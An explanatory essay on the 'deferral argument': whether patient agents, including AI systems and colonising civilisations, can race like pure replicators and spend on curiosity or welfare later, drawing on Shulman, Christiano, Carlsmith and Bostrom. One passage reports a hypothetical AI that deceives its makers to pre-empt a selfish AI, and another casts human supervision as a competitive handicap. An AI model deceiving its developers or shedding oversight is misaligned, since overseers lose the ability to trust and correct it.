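# Deferred consumption: whether patient agents can compete now and pursue curiosity later

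## The argument and the terms it uses

Deferred consumption means building up resources now to spend later on something one values for its own sake. In writing about the very long-term future, it is central to a reply to an old worry about competition. The worry is that agents that spend some of their resources on exploring, understanding or appreciating things have less left for growth, so agents that care only about growth pull ahead and, given enough time, hold nearly everything. The reply, called the deferral argument, is that an agent can compete as hard as any other while the competition lasts, keep its goal unchanged, and spend its resources on that goal once doing so no longer puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

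The researcher Carl Shulman posed a simple version of the question in 2012. He imagined two advanced civilisations that lie close together in an otherwise uninhabited universe and begin to colonise outward at about the same time. The Eudaimonians (from the Greek word for flourishing) want to turn star systems into large numbers of people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand their territory as fast as possible, producing little or negative welfare along the way. Shulman asked how large the Locusts' advantage would be. If it is decisive, they take almost everything. If the two sides are evenly matched and waste nothing, the Eudaimonians end up with half of the reachable universe, which could be half as good, by their standards, as having all of it.

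Shulman answers that they are very nearly matched. The Eudaimonians can postpone the happy lives, expand at close to top speed until they arrive at the most distant galaxies anyone can reach, and only then devote their resources to welfare. An observer who saw only the expansion could hardly tell the two civilisations apart.

The same argument can be made with exploration and appreciation in place of happy lives. A curious civilisation wants to study the worlds it reaches, do mathematics that has no use, and look at things because they are worth looking at. If it devotes a century of industry to these pursuits, it can't use that industry to build the next wave of probes, while the Locusts divert none of theirs in this way. The question is whether such curiosity can last in a universe that also contains Locusts.

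People still worry, now often about AI, that agents will lose their values under Malthusian competition, in which numbers grow until each agent has barely enough to survive. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) takes this worry from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" and applies it to AI systems, which can replicate very quickly.

### Consumption, investment and two kinds of curiosity

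Consuming here means using resources for something an agent values in itself, so that they no longer add to its growth or defence. Investing means using resources to have more of them later. The same object can serve either purpose. A civilisation is investing if it builds a telescope to find fuel, but consuming if it builds it for the view.

This depends on the distinction between terminal value, which an agent places on something for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it places on something for what it brings about. Curiosity can have either kind of value, and much confusion comes from conflating the two. Locusts would need a good deal of instrumental curiosity to build spaceships and solve new problems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is otherwise fairly gloomy about locusts, stresses that they would keep learning and growing more intelligent (Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript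 of talk on can goodness compete*). A commenter on the LessWrong version of Millidge's talk goes further, arguing that an AI with enough strategic competence doesn't need a drive towards curiosity, because it can work out when exploring is useful and explore then.

So competition threatens only the exploration that continues after it stops giving a competitive advantage, not science as a whole. Only an agent with curiosity as a terminal value would spend resources on that exploration.

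Carlsmith also separates three things that usually occur together: the labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. In his example of a parent who hires a guard for the children, the guard does the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent cares about. The deferral argument depends on a similar separation, because a curious civilisation may do nothing that looks curious while it competes, and its curiosity then shows only in the purpose of its work.

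The argument involves three kinds of agent. A pure replicator wants only to grow or spread, and never consumes. An early spender has some other terminal value and consumes during the resource race, the period in which unclaimed resources go to whoever expands fastest. A patient agent has the same terminal value as the early spender but postpones consumption to compete.

Shulman calls pure replicators "Locusts." Carlsmith uses the same word, though during his talk he came to regret it and suggested "power maximizer" as less insulting. He also describes locusts as "consuming" resources, meaning that they use them up. In the economist's sense they consume nothing, since all the resources they use go into further growth.

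A patient agent's goal need not be a good one. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips also has a terminal value other than growth, and it too can wait. In Carlsmith's comparison, this agent and a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, act the same way until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happiness. The general idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption after a term in game theory, is that an agent can keep its share of resources by copying any rival's way of gaining them, whatever the two of them value. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) framed it for humans facing AI systems with different goals, assuming that for any strategy such a system could use, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence" over the future. Flexible influence, which can later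 be used for any purpose, is what a patient agent tries to store up.

### Losing holdings and losing share

The claim that curious agents would be "outcompeted" can mean two things, which Bostrom (2004) distinguished in *The Future of Human Evolution*. The deferral argument has to answer both.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a future in which people can upload their minds, running them as software and copying them at will. In one of his scenarios, uploads outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until perhaps nobody conscious remains. In another, consciousness survives, but constant drudgery crowds out everything that people do for its own sake. He lists humour, love, art, sport, philosophy and scientific discovery among the things that would be lost, so the loss of terminal curiosity was part of the argument from the start. He calls those who keep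 consciousness and "hobbyist interests" eudaemonic agents, and compares them to people who grow their own vegetables though others could do it more efficiently.

Eudaemonic agents might gradually lose their resources to rivals and die out, as a species does when a fitter one takes over its habitat. But Bostrom points out that they might also survive indefinitely, in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. An agent's share is the fraction of total wealth it holds, as distinct from the absolute amount.

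An agent's holdings can grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose a pure replicator and an early spender start with 100 units each, and reinvested resources return 3 per cent a year. The replicator reinvests everything. The early spender consumes 1 per cent of its holdings each year, so it grows at 2 per cent. After a century, the early spender has about 724 units and the replicator has about 1,922. The early spender has more than seven times what it started with, and nobody has taken anything from it, but its share has dropped from a half to 27 per cent. After five centuries at the same rates, its share would be below 1 per cent, though its holdings would have grown almost 20,000-fold.

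Bostrom calls this outcome a disaster, even though an agent that is seven times richer might reasonably not care what its neighbour has. He objects to the lost opportunity, because the fitness-maximisers take space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. He adds in a note that strict property rights would not prevent this, since they protect only what the eudaemonic agents already own, and the more efficient expanders would reach unclaimed territory first. He refers here to the economist Robin Hanson's model of a colonisation race. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson writes that anyone content to achieve their current values with the resources they can muster now must accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour.

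The deferral argument is that these are not the only options. A patient agent in the early spender's place would reinvest everything, reach 1,922 units like the replicator, and still hold half the total. If the race ended then, it could spend all 1,922 units on exploration. The early spender consumes about 312 units over the century and has 724 left, for a lifetime total of roughly 1,037. On these invented figures, waiting nearly doubles the amount of exploration. This assumes that the race does end and that a unit of exploration is worth as much late as early.

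### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. *The goal costs almost nothing to carry.* A patient agent has to store its terminal value and act on it at the right time, and a pure replicator is free of that burden. If the burden slows the patient agent noticeably, its share shrinks just as the early spender's does, only more slowly.
2. *The agent is willing to wait.* This is a matter of time preference, the rate at which an agent values a benefit less merely because it comes later. An agent with a strong time preference will spend early even if it can see what that does to its share.
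3. *What the agent values can wait.* Happy lives can presumably begin late as well as early. Exploration is a harder case, since some of what was worth exploring may be gone by the end of the race, or the agent may already have learned it in the course of competing.
4. *The goal survives unchanged.* The agent that finally spends may be a distant successor of the one that decided to wait. Goal preservation means keeping the terminal value the same through all the copying, learning, self-modification and delegation in between.
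5. *A time comes when spending is safe, and the agent recognises it.* There must be little left to claim, and holding resources must cost much less than seizing them, a condition that goes by the name of defence dominance. The agent must also notice that the time has come. Otherwise it ends up among the survivors whom Bostrom mentions in passing, who stay competitive only by keeping their eudaemonic inclinations "perpetually suppressed".
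6. *Enough is left to spend.* Racers may engage in commons burning, which is using up resources in order to claim others slightly sooner than a rival. A patient agent could then keep its full share of very little.

The conclusion is that selection need not remove curiosity as a terminal value.

The conclusion that terminal curiosity need not disappear is weaker than it may sound. If its premises hold, the argument removes one reason for expecting that disappearance, namely that curious agents must give up some growth to pursue their curiosity. It gives no reason to think that selection favours curiosity over other terminal values, and it applies unchanged to a paperclip maximiser. Nor does it explain where curious agents come from. If none of the agents that enter the race value exploration for its own sake, patience will not give them that value.

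Most of the premises can hold partially, and the losses from each compound. Suppose a patient agent finishes the race with 40 per cent of everything, there is an even chance that its goal has survived, and a quarter of its holdings is left to spend after burning and guarding. The expected amount that goes to curiosity is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5 per cent of what there was to win. That is far below the half that Shulman's Eudaimonians could hope for, but still well above zero. If the agent never stops waiting, however, or if what it was waiting for has gone, the result is zero no matter how well it does on the rest.

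### Where the argument comes from

Bostrom raised the idea as an objection to his own proposal to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He saw that an economist might find this unnecessary, because people who value eudaemonic activities can pay for them, and nobody today thinks that governments must tax investment to make sure that people consume. Perhaps individuals in a free market would strike the right balance between eudaemonic "consumption" and non-eudaemonic "investment". The investment would yield resources for eudaemonic consumption later, so this is a form of deferral, though Bostrom did not call it that.

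He gave three reasons to doubt that the market would manage it. Non-eudaemonic agents might grow powerful enough to rob eudaemonic ones, by force or by bending the law. The values of the eudaemonic population might change over time. And if many people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the far future, each may leave others to pay for them, so that nobody does. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could keep evolution on a good course.

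Near the end of the paper, Bostrom observes that eudaemonic powers which foresee their own defeat may cut back on eudaemonic activities before anyone overruns them. He counts this as a further loss, since the damage would arrive earlier. A defender of deferral would recommend much the same behaviour, but cutting back is a form of saving only if the competition eventually stops. Otherwise it is a loss.

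Shulman took up the defence eight years later for the case of space colonisation, where the race has a natural end because there is a most distant galaxy to reach. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, then argued more generally that selection rewards patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants a universe full of happy people, and whose rival wants a universe full of copies of himself, would be foolish to start creating happy people while the rival expands unchecked. They would instead gather resources in a similar way, or join with others to stop the rival, and spend later.

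The history of life does not fit this argument, as Christiano acknowledges. Animals with drives to multiply have spread, and nobody has found a species that waits for the sake of something else. He argues that animals do not choose their actions by reasoning back from a distant outcome, so they multiply only if they have drives that push them to it directly. Human organisations have a milder form of the same problem, and those that value expansion for its own sake expand more easily than those that value it only as a means. Parents and founders also cannot reliably pass their values on to the next generation. He expects both limits to disappear if people ever build agents that plan properly over long periods and control what their successors value. The historical record can do little to confirm this forecast, because it concerns agents that did not exist when he wrote.

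## What it costs to carry an unused goal through the race

Suppose an agent's resources earn a return of r a year and the agent consumes a fraction c of them each year. With continuous growth, an agent that starts with W units has W × e^((r − c)t) after t years. A rival that starts with the same amount, earns the same return and consumes nothing has W × e^(rt). The first agent therefore has e^(−ct) times as much as its rival. This ratio depends on the consumption rate and the length of the race but not on r, so it is the same in a boom as in a slump.

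After a thousand years, an early spender with c at 1 per cent a year has e^(−10) as much as its rival, or about 0.005 per cent. Spending less only delays this, since an agent that spends a tenth of a per cent a year reaches the same ratio after ten thousand years. A patient agent sets c at zero, so the ratio stays at one however long the race lasts.

The timing of the spending matters too. An agent that spends nine-tenths of its wealth on the first day and nothing afterwards drops to a tenth of its rival's holdings and stays there. An agent that spends 1 per cent a year falls below a tenth after 230 years and keeps falling. In a long race, an agent that can't defer all its spending would therefore do better to spend part of its wealth at the start and lock the rest away.

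Christiano treats impatience as a one-time loss that leaves the contest otherwise unchanged. In his example, an AI system holds 1 per cent of the world's resources and puts all of it into long-term influence, while humans hold the other 99 per cent and put in only a tenth of theirs. The AI system then ends up with about 10 per cent of the influence. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, found this too glib, because a one-time loss could still be a large part of everything there was to win. The loss is also one-time only if the humans leave the saved portion untouched. If they keep drawing on it, the loss compounds.

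Any lasting handicap enters the formula in the same way as consumption. If carrying a goal lowers an agent's growth rate by d, its holdings relative to its rival's shrink by a factor of e^(−dt) over t years, even if it never spends anything on the goal. To finish a thousand-year race with 99 per cent of what its rival has, the agent needs a d below about one in 100,000 per year. Over ten billion years, the limit is one in a trillion. The deferral argument therefore works only if carrying the goal has almost no effect on the agent's growth rate.

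### Shulman's estimate for a space probe

Shulman roughly estimated how much extra data an unused goal would require in space colonisation. His civilisations expand with self-replicating probes, which fly to a star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies onward. Each probe needs an AI, astronomical observations for navigation and a library of technology, which together might come to many exabytes of data or more. Shulman suggests that instructions to switch eventually to producing welfare might add one part in a billion. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes, so this allows a gigabyte of instructions for each exabyte on board, about as much text as a thousand long books. The instructions could specify what to create, or just tell the probe to obey orders that travel behind the frontier.

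Data storage is also a small part of a probe. Propulsion, manufacturing equipment and protection against impacts could outweigh it by orders of magnitude, so Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts over 10 billion light years, a gap that light crosses in under four days.

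Shulman's estimates are illustrative guesses, not derived from a probe design. They hold only if the probe needs an enormous database anyway, the database makes up very little of the probe's mass, and the goal is short enough to write down. They also leave out the resources needed to guard the goal against change.

A simple geometric model shows how much room for error there is. Two civilisations start 10 light years apart, the distance in one of Shulman's examples. They set out on the same day at almost the speed of light, into a ball of evenly spread galaxies 10 billion light years in radius. The model leaves out the expansion of space, and each galaxy goes to whoever arrives first.

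| Slowdown caused by the goal | Lag after 10 billion light years | Slower civilisation's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light years | 49.96% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light year | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light years | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 light years | about 0.01% |

The slower civilisation's share collapses once its lag reaches the distance between the two starting points, because the faster one can then get in front of it and enclose it. Shulman's figure is well below that threshold, but with a slowdown of only one in a billion, the Eudaimonians would lose three-quarters of their half.

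The starting distance matters just as much. Civilisations that begin a million light years apart could tolerate a slowdown 100,000 times larger. Two that launch from the same solar system have almost no head start on each other in any direction, and in this model a slowdown of even one part in a trillion gives nearly everything to the faster one. In that case the argument depends on another of Shulman's points, that supernovae, meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would outweigh the resulting four-day lag, so luck would decide who reached a given galaxy first.

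The space needed to store curiosity as a goal depends on what the agent values. A general preference for whatever it can learn most from might need only a short description. The particular mixture of things that people find interesting or beautiful would need a longer one, though a gigabyte per exabyte of storage is a generous allowance.

### Motives and behaviour

The estimate assumes that the goal doesn't affect what the probe does on the way. That assumption matters more than the storage the goal needs, because competition penalises an agent for what it does, not for what it eventually wants.

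In an online discussion of natural selection among AI systems, one participant argued that an AI that cares about human welfare can defer its spending on people if it recognises that it is in a competition. The participant was answering the objection that such AIs will want to spend something on people, and so will be outcompeted by AIs that devote everything to copying themselves. The participant added that deferring would waste some of the universe's resources, but perhaps not much.

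The participant also separated two meanings of altruism. In evolutionary terms, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive prospects and raises someone else's. In everyday speech, altruism depends on motive. A parent who looks after their child out of concern is altruistic in the everyday sense but loses nothing in evolutionary terms. A babysitter who works only for money may help a stranger's child reach adulthood while becoming less likely to have children of their own. Selection works against the babysitter's behaviour but not against the parent's motive. By the same reasoning, terminal curiosity puts an agent at almost no disadvantage until the agent explores at a loss.

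This answers the objection only for agents that can tell they are in a contest. An AI that helps people from habit, without knowing what its rivals are doing, would keep helping even as it shrank. The same is true of a creature that explores because it enjoys it.

A motive might even be an advantage. People decide which AI systems to keep and copy, and they may favour the ones that seem to care about them. Shulman made a related point when a reader doubted that anyone would put a benevolent goal into a probe. He replied that the first launch takes a huge mobilisation of resources, and that probes that promise to defend their makers, send something back or build things people value have a better chance of finding backers than a swarm of Locusts. The reader was sceptical about shipping physical resources between stars but thought scientific information a more plausible return, which could help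 a curious civilisation raise money for a launch.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In an essay of 16 September 2019, Christiano turns the same thought into a general principle. The principle's name comes from the mathematics of games, according to a comment on *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. In some games an extra move can never hurt. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

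The version for long-run influence also rests on symmetry, and Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor. Suppose that an AI system with alien goals controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and that humans control the rest, divided into 99 groups with as much as the AI system each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI system does, each should end up with as much influence as it has, which leaves humans with 99 per cent in total. This is easy to picture for ordinary accumulation, because each group can earn money exactly as the AI system does and keep it for its own use.

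Copying is harder when a strategy depends on having allies. An agent can favour partners who share its values, and a rival can copy this only if its own values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies but not the other way round. So if curious agents are rare among the competitors, patience lets them build the same factories as a replicator but not gather as many allies.

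Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build smart AI systems without learning to give them the goals they want. Others are that values change between generations, institutions have agendas of their own, human bodies are fragile, people can be manipulated, and some values are easier to spread than others. He also lists threats, recklessness, the possibility that agents with simple goals can join forces more easily, and the possibility that much of our influence runs through simulations. The last is that people care about things besides the long-term future, including spending early and how they acquire resources. He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the exceptions. He adds that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority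 instead of copying it.

Agents that don't care whether the world is destroyed gain an advantage from being reckless, though Christiano doubts that this matters much. He has no strong view on how serious threats would be, but can imagine them being a big problem. In his example, 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half, and the other 99 per cent can't copy them. A curious agent is exposed to such threats because it wants there to be something left to explore. But a pure replicator also needs a universe to spread into, so it has no special advantage here, and the danger comes from some other kind of rival.

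Curiosity can make it harder to join forces. Pure replicators might merge easily if they all want the same simple thing, but two curious civilisations may want to investigate different things. Christiano suggests that agents who disagree could pool their resources and then either divide the proceeds or hold a lottery for control of them. That would recover much of the benefit of a merger if everyone honours the agreement.

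### Which failures affect a curious agent

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith listed failures that overlap with Christiano's but concern good values in general. He is more pessimistic than Christiano and thinks the assumption may well be false in important ways. But most of his examples are a greater burden for an agent that has moral commitments than for one that simply wants to know things.

A moral constraint on means is the clearest example of a handicap in the race. A paperclip maximiser is willing to lie, cheat and steal, and a good agent might not be. Curiosity alone doesn't forbid these acts, and neither do some moral outlooks, so the handicap falls mainly on agents that follow rules whatever the consequences. The participant in the discussion of AI selection imagined an AI that cares about human welfare and deceives its makers to stop a selfish AI from taking over first. This is only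 moderately comforting, because someone who hopes that curiosity will survive probably hopes that honesty will too, and it is easier to argue that curiosity will survive than that both will.

Carlsmith also worries that winning strategies may be bad by the agent's own values, because they involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. He thinks that a century of success for liberal societies is weak evidence about which political systems would win in the long run. The agent can still copy such a strategy and keep its share, but doing so sacrifices some of what it hoped to gain. A purely curious agent might not object to tyranny, but it would object if the fastest way to expand were to dismantle every planet before anyone had surveyed it. Commons burning, Carlsmith's main fear about pure replicators, has the same structure.

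In Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and competition*, the host illustrated the deferral argument to Carlsmith with utopian gardeners who face an industrial swarm and could build factories like everyone else, then garden later. Carlsmith answered that this might not be enough. If the most competitive strategy destroys what the gardeners want to keep, they must either refuse it or lose much more than the swarm does by adopting it, and either way they bargain from a weaker position.

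Vulnerable dependants are mainly a problem for agents that care about someone. An AI that protects humans has to keep their frail bodies alive, and Christiano points out that a rival could threaten them with an engineered plague or by wrecking the ecosystems they rely on. In an extreme case, he thinks, humans could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, though most people would hate a world that made this necessary. Machines could also be more vulnerable than humans, since they depend on complicated infrastructure of their own.

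An agent whose only terminal value is curiosity has nobody to protect, unless its goal refers to somebody. Christiano observes that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of a goal only while the human is there to ask. The same limit applies to the lighter of Shulman's two designs, in which the probe waits for orders from behind the frontier. The instruction is short because the rest of the goal is stored in whoever will send the orders, and that person or institution has to survive, stay in contact and resist manipulation. A probe that carries its own account of what is worth exploring has to store more, but it doesn't have to protect a sender.

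Persuasion could favour curiosity, because some values are easier to spread than others. An agent with subtle values can't copy a rival that wins converts with simple ones. Christiano's example of an easily spread ideology is "maximize the complexity of the universe", which is closer to terminal curiosity than to most other values, so a movement to explore everything might recruit well. But the movement may spread only a slogan, and a universe full of complexity need not contain anyone who understands it or wants to.

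Reflection is the competitive disadvantage that affects a curious agent most directly. Carlsmith suspects that less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage, even when they make mistakes by their own standards. One reader of the talk added that anyone who wanted to think first would be at a disadvantage in a race to launch space probes. In the geometric model, if two civilisations are 10 light years apart, a one-year delay lowers the late starter's share from 50 to 45 per cent. A ten-year delay leaves it with nothing, because its rival's probes arrive on the day it launches its own. If the two are a million light years apart, a one-year delay makes no noticeable difference.

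An agent that gathers flexible influence can wait to decide which questions it will study and what counts as understanding them. But it has to decide in advance how to race without ruining the things it wants to study. It also has to resist thinking for pleasure, which is a form of early consumption and presumably tempts curious agents more than others.

During questions, Carlsmith conceded that his way of arguing was slightly unfair because he could pick whichever rival happened to have an advantage over good values, and it would be remarkable if the assumption held against every possible rival. Bad agents can have scruples and dependants too, and competition may never produce the rival he fears. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. A patient agent therefore only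 has to match the rivals it actually meets, in the conditions where it meets them, which is much easier than matching every conceivable rival.

### The separate cost of giving an agent its goal

All of this assumes that the agent already has the goal. Instilling the goal could take much more work than preserving it, and Carlsmith treats the two problems separately. It may be hard to make an AI system pursue any chosen goal, or especially hard when nobody knows how to measure the goal. Clicks, for example, are easier to measure than goodness. Even if developers solve this problem completely, the goal itself may still put the system at a disadvantage, for instance by ruling out dishonest strategies.

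Shulman's gigabyte belongs to the second kind of cost. A file that describes curiosity doesn't make a probe curious. Christiano points out that if smart AI systems inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. Curiosity may also be hard to measure. Novelty is fairly easy to count, but a system that seeks novelty may not care about understanding what it finds.

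Wei Dai raised a further difficulty for AI systems that stay under human direction. A system that defers to its users' mistakes, or avoids strategies they can't follow, will fall behind one that does neither. This disadvantage comes from supervision, so a supervised paperclip maximiser would face it equally.

Much of the disadvantage of instilling a goal comes before the race begins, from research and delay. For civilisations 10 light years apart, a year spent learning how to give probes a goal would do about as much damage as a slowdown of one part in 10 billion, a hundred times Shulman's figure. The builders of a pure replicator may need that year too. They avoid the delay only if a carelessly built system would pursue expansion anyway.

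## Patience, discount rates and who ends up with the resources

An agent whose goal doesn't make it less competitive can still fall behind if it doesn't want to wait to pursue that goal. Its willingness to wait depends on two features of its preferences, and "patience" describes only one of them.

Under exponential discounting, an agent with time preference d multiplies the value of a benefit that arrives in t years by e^(−dt). If d is 1 per cent a year, a discovery a century from now counts for 37 per cent as much as the same discovery today, and one in a thousand years counts for about 0.005 per cent. If d is zero, the agent values the discovery equally whenever it arrives.

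The other feature is the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. Economists often express it as a number n, where an extra unit becomes worth 1/2^n as much each time the agent's consumption doubles. If n is zero, an extra unit is always worth the same, so the agent cares only about the total. If n is 2, an extra unit is worth a quarter as much after each doubling. Such an agent dislikes being poor in one century and rich in the next, even if it thinks both centuries matter equally.

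### How much a patient agent chooses to spend

Suppose the agent's wealth is secure, earns a return of r a year for ever, and pays for everything the agent consumes. A unit that it saves for a year grows by r. But the agent values that unit less because of the wait (d), and less again because it will be richer by then (n times the growth rate of its consumption). The agent can't do any better once these effects balance, which happens when its consumption grows at (r − d)/n a year. Its wealth grows at the same rate, so each year it consumes whatever part of the return is left over:

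fraction consumed = r − (r − d)/n = (d + (n − 1)r)/n

An agent with n = 1 and d = 0.1 per cent consumes 0.1 per cent of its wealth each year, whatever the return. Its wealth relative to a pure replicator's therefore halves every 693 years. That hardly matters over a century of competition, but it is ruinous over ten thousand years.

An agent with n at 2, no time preference and a return of 2 per cent consumes 1 per cent of its holdings a year, so its holdings relative to the replicator's halve about every 69 years. It spends early because it expects to be much richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will benefit it less.

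The agent falls behind sooner when growth is faster, because it chooses its rate of consumption, and with n at 2 and d at zero it always consumes half its return. If the rate were fixed, the return would not affect how far an early spender falls behind. By the time the replicator has multiplied its holdings a millionfold, the agent has multiplied its own only a thousandfold, however long that takes. Shulman has suggested that a robotic economy with plenty of untapped energy and minerals could double its capital in months. The agent's relative holdings would then halve with every two doublings, perhaps within a year.

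So patience alone doesn't produce full deferral. The agent must also care about the total more than about an even spread over time. (If n is below 1 and d is small enough, the formula gives a negative number, because for such an agent further waiting always looks better.)

But the formula is too pessimistic for a race that ends, because it assumes that the return lasts for ever. Suppose the same agent, with n at 2 and d at zero, earns 2 per cent a year for a thousand years and then nothing, so that it has to live off its stock. Its best plan is to raise its consumption by 1 per cent a year during the race and keep it level afterwards. How much it holds when the race ends depends on how long the stock has to last.

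| Years the stock must last after the race | Agent's holdings when the race ends, relative to a pure replicator's |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.45% |
| 1 million | 31% |
| 1 billion | 99.8% |

If the agent had expected the 2 per cent return to last for ever, it would have ended the thousand years with 0.005 per cent. With a billion years to provide for, it can consume only a little each year even after winning a great deal, so it has little reason to spend early. An agent that dislikes uneven consumption can therefore still defer nearly everything if its future is long compared with the race. But if the race lasts two thousand years instead of one thousand, the figure for a billion years drops from 99.8 to 2 per cent, because the prize grows so large that the agent would be rich even after spreading it over all those years.

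### Which discount rates make a long wait worthwhile

Shulman returned to space colonisation in 2018 and asked whether it would be a good investment. In a year, the Earth's surface receives roughly a million times the energy that a small interstellar mission would need. Solar collectors built around a star could gather almost ten billion times more energy than the Earth's surface receives. A year of collection at the destination might therefore yield about 10^16 times the energy used for the trip.

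If only energy counts, and the agent compares the energy it spends now with one year's harvest t years later, the trip is worth making when the discount rate d is below ln(10^16)/t, or about 36.8/t.

| Delay before the harvest | Highest time preference at which it is worth the wait |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 37% a year |
| 1,000 years | 3.7% a year |
| 10,000 years | 0.37% a year |
| 1 million years | 0.0037% a year |
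| 10 billion years | about 1 part in 270 million a year |

Shulman concludes that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light and reaching a nearby star within decades would pay for its energy even at today's interest rates. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light or less would do so only if the investor had a low discount rate or construction at the destination were very fast. He assumes that the investor receives a return, mainly scientific and technical information, and that property rights hold over great distances.

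Deferral requires more patience than this. An agent with ordinary human impatience might well launch the probes, but it would want them to start spending on arrival. Shulman's Eudaimonians would need a time preference below one part in 270 million a year to hold back until their probes had reached galaxies ten billion light years away. A bigger prize hardly changes this limit, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the prize. Multiplying the prize by 10^20 raises the limit only to about one part in 120 million. In practice, the agent needs either a time preference of zero or a firm commitment that its impatient successors can't undo.

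Even an agent with no time preference has to allow for losing what it saves. Shulman points out that an investor who pays a 2 per cent tax on wealth each year must discount by at least that much, and that wars and revolutions have a similar effect. But he also cites work by the climate economist Martin Weitzman implying that such risks matter less over very long periods if there is some chance of lasting stability. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it faces a 1 per cent risk of ruin every year, and a 10 per cent chance that its property is perfectly safe. Its chance of keeping its wealth is about 43 per cent over a century and about 10 per cent over either a thousand or ten thousand years, because wealth is very unlikely to last that long except in the safe case. Averaged over ten thousand years, the risk is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.02 per cent a year.

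Early consumption could also slow a colonising civilisation's growth less than the consumption formula implies. Shulman's probes copy themselves from local material, without directly drawing on the solar system's resources. If probe speed limits expansion, a civilisation could consume a lot at home and hardly slow its frontier. It would fall behind only by consuming resources that the frontier could have used.

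### Whether selection favours patience

In a 2013 essay, Christiano argued that selection rewards patience, which is a stronger claim than that patient agents can keep up with others. In his examples, patient investors save more and end up with much of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. He also argued that people who care how government will look in a century will use their political influence for that, while others use theirs to win today's disputes. If selection is efficient, he expects that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what would happen then, and that preferences about what happens to oneself will gradually lose influence.

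Patience can't accumulate through selection if nobody passes it on, which is part of Christiano's explanation for the lack of historical examples. A foundation, for instance, can grow only by hiring, and new staff slowly shift its values back towards those of the people it can hire. A patient founder may therefore build up a fortune that impatient successors spend. Similarly, in economic models where people die and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random, wealth does not end up with a few patient families.

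Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes Christiano's optimism with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population rises whenever the group spreads faster than average. Crawford starts with 1 per cent of the population as "aligned longtermists", people who care about the distant future and roughly share Christiano's values. If they spread 50 per cent faster than everyone else, they reach 10 per cent after five rounds and 60 per cent after ten.

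He then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2 per cent of the population and spread 20 per cent faster than the aligned group. The aligned group's share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps growing. Crawford concedes that any one fanatical group is unlikely to keep such a lead for ever. In another version of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns being the fastest, and the steadier aligned group can still outnumber them because each fanatical group spends most of its time shrinking.

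This is a good objection to the view that a patient future will be a good one. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that selection favours patience, since Crawford's fanatics are patient too. It also doesn't count against the deferral argument, which applies to patient agents whatever their goals. Crawford chose the speeds at which the groups spread for illustration. He says there is no principled way to estimate them, and he concludes that people should be deeply uncertain, not that fanatics will win.

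Crawford's argument about hesitation, which resembles Carlsmith's worry about reflective agents, is a bigger problem for deferral. People who care about the distant future have more reason to fear irreversible mistakes and to doubt their own values, so they may hold back from drastic action while others go ahead. Short-sighted people can also do things with very long-lasting effects, and Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. But people can have a lasting effect on the future without gaining a lasting share of its resources, as when someone changes the climate by accident. A patient agent loses its share by hesitating only if this delays investment or lets a rival lock in an outcome first.

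### Who ends up owning the capital

Economists have a more exact version of Christiano's point about investors. Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that, if people differ in patience, the most patient will eventually own everything. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, worked this out for households that live for ever, earn wages, and can't borrow against future wages. In the long run, the return on capital settles at the most patient household's rate of time preference. If that is 1 per cent, a household with a rate of 1.1 per cent finds saving slightly unattractive, so it runs down its capital until it has only its wages. Any gap in patience eventually has this effect, though a small one may take a very long time.

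The most patient household does not end up with all the capital in every model. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, found a condition on the economy's technology that guarantees this outcome, but they also constructed an economy in which the most patient household returns to owning no capital infinitely often. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, added new people who arrive with no wealth and whose interests the existing households ignore. In some cases, less patient people in their model also hold capital permanently. Such newcomers matter for the deferral argument because a resource race may keep producing new competitors.

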